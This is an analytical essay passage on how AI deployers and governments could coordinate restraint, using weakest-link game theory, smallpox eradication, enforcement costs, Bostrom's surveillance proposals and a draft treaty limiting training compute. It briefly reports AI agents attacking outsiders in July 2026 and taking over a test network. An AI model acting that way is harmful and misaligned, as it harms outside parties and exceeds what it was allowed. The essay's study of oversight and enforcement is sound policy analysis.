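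Suppose two countries gain 2 and 6 respectively from each unit of the shared level Q, which is the lower of the levels they provide, and providing a level q costs a country q²/2. On its own, the first country would stop at 2, because going further would cost it more than it gains, and the second would stop at 6. Without an agreement, the shared level is therefore 2. Their combined net gain is highest at a level of 4.

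| Level provided by both | Less interested country | Keener country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Moving to 4 lowers the less interested country's payoff by 2 and raises the keener one's by 6. The less interested country would refuse a treaty that only required it to do more, but any payment between 2 and 6 from the keener country leaves both better off. Caparrós and Finus prove that, in general, a treaty that raises the level can be stable only with transfers, and that at least one such stable treaty always exists when countries differ. Even a treaty among all the countries can be stable, which is rare under summation, where stable groups tend to be small. However, when the differences between countries make a treaty stable, the gains from having one tend to be small.

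Help in kind can serve the same purpose as money. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) considers parties who know only their own costs. Everyone benefits if even one party's costs are likely to fall, so the others may gain by giving that party better technology. Giving technology doesn't always work, and talking may be useless if the parties can say too little about their costs.

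### The last case of smallpox

Smallpox eradication is the clearest real case in which every country had to succeed. According to Barrett's essay for Resources, the disease was killing over a million people a year when the campaign began, nearly all of them in poor countries. Rich countries also stood to gain from eradication, because they had to keep using an expensive and sometimes dangerous vaccine for as long as a traveller could bring the disease back.

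Partial success would have saved many lives, since each country that eliminated smallpox prevented its own deaths. But if the disease had survived in one country, all the others would have had to keep vaccinating. The campaign therefore had one benefit that grew with each country's success and another that came only once every country had succeeded.

The last naturally occurring case of smallpox appeared in Somalia in 1977. Health workers isolated the patient and vaccinated the people he had met. Barrett thinks smallpox would still exist if they hadn't. The campaign cost roughly $300 million. Countries where the disease was still spreading paid about two thirds of that, and foreign donors paid the rest. The donors' share worked much like the transfers in Caparrós and Finus's model, because the countries that would save on vaccination helped those with the most work to do.

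No government wanted to keep smallpox, so the weakest link was whichever country was least able to find and isolate its patients. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could have eradicated smallpox after that. He compares smallpox with polio, which survived in places such as the Afghanistan-Pakistan border region.

The campaign also had to succeed only once, whereas a restraint norm has to hold every year. If each of 50 deployers independently has a 99.9% chance of complying each year, the chance that all of them comply is 95% in a single year but only 61% over ten years.

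### Would AI deployers behave like the players?

The largest difference between the minimum-effort game and deployment is that the player with the lowest effort loses along with everyone else, while a deployer may profit from defecting. A bonus for choosing 1 would add this incentive to the game. If the bonus were $0.70, a player whose companions all chose 7 would earn $1.40 by choosing 1 and $1.30 by joining them. The best outcome, in which everyone chooses 7, would no longer be stable, however much the players trusted each other. With a bonus of $0.30, it would still be stable but more fragile, since a player with 14 companions would have to be 98% sure that each of them would choose 7, instead of 95%.

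The temptation to defect may grow as more deployers comply. A shop with the only unrestrained sales agent in town probably gains more from it than a shop whose rivals all have unrestrained agents too. In the example with p = 0.1, complying is worth 10% of V to the last potential defector. If being the sole defector brings in 12% of V, full compliance breaks down even though everybody agrees about the danger. The tipping argument then works only up to a point, because each deployer that joins increases the profit from defecting as well as making it safer for others to comply.

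The evidence on pledges is also weaker when a player gains from others' compliance whether or not he complies himself. Devetag and Ortmann discuss a two-player game in which each player chooses between a cautious option and a risky one. The risky option pays 1,000 if both players take it and nothing if only one does. In one version the cautious option always pays 800, so a player who plans to be cautious gains nothing by promising to take the risk. In another version the cautious option pays 900 if the partner takes the risk and 700 if he doesn't. A player then wants his partner to take the risk whatever he plans to do himself, so his promise reveals little. Experiments support this distinction. A company that profits when its rivals hold back is like a player in the second version, and its pledge is worth much less unless others can check what it does. Experiments in which players could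 observe each other's actions found better coordination, especially when the players had also stated their intentions.

Other deployers may doubt the danger. One that puts p at 0.01 thinks complying is worth at most 1% of V, and won't give up 5% of V for it even if everybody else complies. Tipping can't persuade such a deployer, and, as with the unilateralist's curse, a large group will probably contain one. A payment of a little over 4% of V would make up the difference. But if doubters get paid, more deployers will claim to doubt the danger, and Caparrós and Finus's result assumes that everyone knows how much each country really gains. Better evidence about the risk would be harder to exploit. None of these models covers somebody who wants a catastrophe.

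A deployer that wants to comply but can't is much closer to the smallpox case. Neither OpenAI nor AISI meant its agents to attack outsiders in July 2026, and a smaller company would probably find such behaviour harder to prevent or even notice. Barbieri and Malueg's argument for sharing technology applies quite directly here. A leading company that gave away its monitoring software would lower the cost of compliance for the deployers most likely to fail and make itself safer too.

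Of the laboratory findings, the effect of group size should apply best to AI deployers, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who doesn't comply, whatever the members' motives. This favours an agreement among the few companies with the most capable closed models. They know each other, deal with each other repeatedly and can talk, and small groups in the laboratory did well under those conditions. Releasing a comparable open-weight model would end those conditions. The experiments that kept large groups at a high effort added newcomers slowly and told them what the group had achieved. A release, however, can add hundreds of deployers within days, most of whom have never dealt with one another.

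## How much enforcement is worth paying for?

Trust alone is unlikely to hold together a group that can gain hundreds of members within days, so a restraint norm that requires nearly everyone to comply would have to rely on enforcement. How much enforcement is worth depends on how many defectors are left when it stops. Suppose 20 deployers are defecting, a programme of inspections and penalties would cut that number to ten, and extending the programme would cut it to zero. The table uses the risk formula to show by how many percentage points the programme and its extension would each lower the yearly risk of a catastrophe.

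| Per-defector risk p | Programme: from 20 defectors to ten | Extension: from ten to none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 65 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% chance that p is 0.1, 90% chance that it is 0.001 | 3.2 | 7.4 |

If harms simply add up, the programme and the extension each remove half the harm.

The extension will probably cost more, because the last defectors are the hardest to find. If inspectors pick deployers at random from a pool of 1,000, and deployers can change their agents between visits, it takes an average of 50 visits to find a defector when there are 20 and 1,000 visits when only one is left. The programme would need about 670 visits in total and the extension about 2,930, or 4.4 times as many.

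At p = 0.001, the extension therefore takes 4.4 times the work for the same benefit. Even at p = 0.1, that extra work brings only 2.9 times the benefit. Stopping the last defectors can thus bring the least benefit per visit even when it matters most for safety. The later visits are still worth making as long as their benefit exceeds their cost. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year, removing each percentage point of yearly risk is worth $1 trillion a year. Stopping the last defector is then worth $10 trillion a year at p = 0.1 and $100 billion at p = 0.001. Either sum would pay for many visits, so the harder question is what powers the inspectors would need.

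### When nobody knows how dangerous one defector is

The bottom row of the table is for a government that thinks one defector is probably not very dangerous but isn't sure. It is a weighted average of the rows above it, so the extension is worth 0.1 × 65 + 0.9 × 1, or about 7.4 points. Of these, 6.5 come from a possibility that the government considers only 10% likely. A fairly small credence can therefore justify strong enforcement, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

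As in the earlier example of an uncertain p, putting the average (here 0.0109) into the formula overstates the benefits. It would make the programme worth 9.3 points and the extension 10.4, when the extension is actually worth more than twice as much as the programme.

Because of this difference, a government that decides one step at a time can make the wrong choice. If the programme and the extension each cost $5 trillion a year, the government would reject the programme, which saves only $3.2 trillion on its own, and never consider the extension, which saves a further $7.4 trillion. Together they save $10.6 trillion for $10 trillion, so it makes sense to do both or neither.

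The argument for the extension also depends on getting the number of defectors close to zero. If the extension stalls at five defectors, it saves 2.9 points and isn't worth its price, but if it stalls at one, it saves 6.3 and is still worth it. With a 10% chance that p is 0.9 instead of 0.1, leaving even one defector loses most of the benefit, because removing nine of the ten saves only 1.8 points, while removing the last one saves 9.1. An enforcement agency that expects to miss at least one defector should therefore be much less willing to spend heavily if its main worry is a very high p.

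A small change in credence can also reverse the decision. At a price of $5 trillion, the extension is worthwhile only if the government thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that p is 0.1. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell 5% from 10%, so a calculation like this can show what a disagreement about enforcement depends on, but can't settle the disagreement.

Experience would settle the question fairly quickly, at least in this example. If 20 defectors got through a year without a catastrophe, the credence that p is 0.1 should fall from 10% to 1.4%, and the extension would then be worth only 1.9 points. But the government would have run a 10.6% risk of a catastrophe to find out. A quiet year is also weak evidence about next year's agents, which may be much more capable. The case for strong enforcement can therefore recur, even if every earlier alarm was false.

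### Watching everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the source of the types of vulnerability discussed earlier, gives the most ambitious answer to what it would take to get to zero. The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone wants forbidden, nothing reliably solves the most serious problems between states, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

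Bostrom proposes two remedies, preventive policing inside countries and strong global governance between them. How strict they have to be depends on the danger. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, he thinks it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack control over its citizens. For harms that build up slowly, such as those from greenhouse gas emissions, he thinks states can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

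His picture of extreme policing is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people that is about $1.1 trillion a year, close to the value of one percentage point of risk in the example above. In purely financial terms, the Panopticon would almost pay for itself even at p = 0.001, but the serious objections are to its other effects.

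Bostrom lists many of these himself. Surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who knew that everything was recorded might stop saying anything unusual. If a bad ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that something better was possible. He suggests building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, since nobody could set it up within days of a dangerous discovery, but he admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to approve any use of the system.

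He claims only that the hypothesis is a reason for such measures, about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and not that the benefits outweigh these dangers. Critics sometimes miss how limited this claim is. A comment on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only for certain inventions, such as the pandemic weapon. The bottom row of the table shows roughly how the dangers would enter the calculation. If the enforcement needed to remove the last ten defectors had its own yearly chance of causing something as bad as the catastrophe, such as a permanent tyranny, it would be worth having only if that chance were below 7.4%. If p were known to be 0.001, the chance would have to be below 1%.

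Another forum post, *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The objection is weaker for AI because careless deployers could cause one without wanting to, but the Panopticon doesn't handle them well. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop actions that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, and telling an agent to raise a shop's profit isn't such an action. The tag would also record only the shop owner's instruction, not what the agent did on a distant server over the next month.

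Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose order on the rest would suffice. The other gap is that nobody could stop that superpower if it ran a maximizing agent of its own.

### Accusing the innocent

Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can build a nuclear bomb at home. He expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an attack whatever the penalty. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, so jailing a hundred innocent people for each of them would mean about 800,000 innocent prisoners.

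Monitoring AI deployers could easily produce the same ratio. Suppose a million deployers include ten defectors, and a monitoring system catches 99% of defectors while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 innocent deployers and catch about ten guilty ones, with about a 10% chance of missing at least one. Making the system more sensitive would catch more defectors but usually also increase false accusations.

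The problem nearly disappears in a small group. With five companies, the same system would make a false accusation about once in 200 rounds of checks. The consequences of an accusation also matter a great deal. Wrongly pausing an agent for a day while somebody reviews its instructions is tolerable even if it happens 1,000 times, but wrongly sending 1,000 people to prison is not.

### Watching the chips

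*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, and one of its main attractions is a smaller group to watch. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, bring in as many other countries as possible, and verify each other's compliance.

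The draft bans training a model with more than 10^24 calculations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many. For training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips (a common AI processor made by Nvidia), or the equivalent, must keep them in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Other articles require tracking of new chips from the factory onwards, ban research that would make training more efficient, and protect whistleblowers.

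For each cluster size, Scher and colleagues estimate how long authorities would need to register the clusters and how long one cluster would take to reach the banned amount of training.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Authorities register it by | Time to reach the banned amount |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
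| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |
| 1 | Never | 32 years |

The time needed to find clusters rises steeply as they get smaller, just as the number of visits does in the inspection example. But small clusters are also slow, so the authorities would find most clusters at about the time they became dangerous. Because the clusters that are hardest to find can do the least harm, this is a much better answer than the Panopticon to the cost of finding the last defectors.

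It may not stay that way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could do in 81 days what once took them two years, which is why the draft also bans research. A hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips would also reach the limit in about a week if their owners could link them efficiently. The draft forbids such links and research into training across scattered sites, but inspectors would have to find the clusters to enforce the ban on links.

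For a restraint norm, the draft's largest gap is that it regulates training but not most uses of existing models. People could keep running models released before the agreement, including ones they had already downloaded, and give them any goal. Scher and colleagues accept this because the models that existed in August 2025 didn't seem able to help much with building a superintelligence. They warn that once someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would need more invasive controls on its use.

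That condition is harder to rely on in late 2026. OpenAI's researchers now get 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day they work themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Agents have also taken over a hardened, though undefended, test network. An agreement signed today would leave maximizing agents legal unless it covered what deployers do with such models.

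### Who checks the two strongest members?

The draft says developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and it allows members to act against any country that tries, including one that never signed. Sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council normally come first. After that, a member may sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy a facility with military force. This would close the gap left by countries outside the coalition, but only if members were willing to bomb a data centre and accept the risk of war.

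A false accusation could therefore be far more serious than a wrongly paused agent. The draft presumes that any unauthorized development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so a laboratory that exceeded them for a harmless scientific purpose would start under suspicion. The presumption makes evasion harder because nobody has to prove what a developer intended. Officials could approve exceptions in advance for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but a member with credible evidence of a violation could act before anyone had tested that evidence.

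Surprise inspections and most other decisions require agreement between the United States and China, which initially make up the whole executive council. Either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had attacked another country without good reason. Each could still use its own intelligence services to watch the other, but smaller members would have no comparable protection against the two states best able to break the rules.

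Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and monitor computing, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that limiting each authority's scope would reduce abuse. Their argument is persuasive for somebody who expects superintelligence soon. Somebody who thinks it distant or impossible would see new powers over researchers and little benefit, so the disagreement about civil liberties is partly about p.

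### "Others will do it anyway"

Each deployer can object that its restraint is pointless while others refuse to comply. Its restraint keeps a share (1 − p)^k of its full value when k others defect, according to the formula for the marginal defector. This share is the chance that none of those k deployers causes a catastrophe.

| Per-defector risk p | 5 others defect | 20 others defect | 50 others defect |
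|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | About 0% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

The futility argument holds in the top right of the table, where the other deployers will almost certainly cause a catastrophe whatever this one does. It fails in the bottom row, where 50 reckless rivals reduce the value of holding back by only a twentieth. People who say each agent poses little danger can't also use other deployers' behaviour as an excuse, unless they expect their customers to switch to those deployers.

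The argument also holds at any value of p if all of the activity immediately moves to a new supplier that is just as dangerous. If only half of it moves, the figures in the table halve.

Replacement also takes time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up during an American pause, and that if only the two countries agreed to pause, somebody else might take a couple of years. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days in December 2026 suggests that the six-month estimate may now be too long. Delays this short are not enough if safe superintelligence needs decades of research, but they are enough to fix a known flaw in a power company's software.

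Even where the argument is sound, it is a better reason to act together than to give up. With 20 defectors at p = 0.1, one deployer stopping alone lowers the risk by 1.4 percentage points. If all 20 stop, the risk falls by 88 points, an average of 4.4 per deployer. A deployer in that position has a weak reason to stop alone but a strong reason to accept a rule that binds everyone.

### Slowing down on condition that others do

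Staff at the leading AI companies made this argument in July 2026, but about the speed of AI development rather than what agents pursue. In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they ask the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they aren't asking any company to slow down yet. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

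The statement's full text, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, said more bluntly that nobody is willing to stop alone and that survival therefore depends on coordination. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but in an early count only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees and 3.3% of OpenAI's had signed it, along with 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The shares among researchers were probably higher, because many employees don't work on AI models.

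Nate Soares thought the statement was too mild. It calls for time to work on "security measures" and "oversight", among other things, and he objected that these two would do little against an AI that could improve itself. But a stronger statement would probably have attracted fewer signatures, and preparing to slow down is useful to people who disagree about whether they will ever need to.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the others do. If that is right, a company would break an agreement even if it fully trusted its rivals, so the agreement would need penalties. The companies might instead be playing something closer to the minimum-effort game, where players are glad to do their part once they are sure the others will do theirs. In that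 case, reliable inspection would be nearly enough. The statement fits both games, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a rule that bound everyone.

For agreements between countries, Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* for planning on the harsher assumption. Wagman, who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks perfect verification is impossible but unnecessary. The two countries could agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, that would require specified work to slow or stop. Detection would then have to be likely enough, and the penalty severe enough, that neither side would find cheating worthwhile. In the simplest version, the chance of detection times the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating. With a 20% chance, the penalty has to be more than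 five times the gain.

Deterrence of this kind suits additive harms better than a strict weakest link. If it has a 95% chance of deterring each of ten potential cheaters, it prevents about 95% of the cheating but leaves a 40% chance that at least one cheats.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) goes further than the July statement. Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment (getting an AI to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He wants "widely mandated safety bars" for further development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until these exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he says OpenAI will hold off on further scaling on its own "as needed".

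That promise conflicts with the futility argument, since OpenAI would be holding back while others might not. Yet Pachocki also says OpenAI is directing its research towards self-improving AI, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. His strongest reason for continuing quickly is that the world will need powerful, well-behaved AI to defend itself against other AI. The Next Web notes that the essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and on the same day the company reported how much work its agents were doing.

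The promise may be sincere, but it is hard to check. Pachocki doesn't say what result would make OpenAI stop, for how long, or who outside the company would know. A rival deciding whether to slow down too would have little evidence to rely on. In a race where each company waits for assurance about the others, a published condition for stopping that auditors could verify would be more useful than a general willingness to stop.
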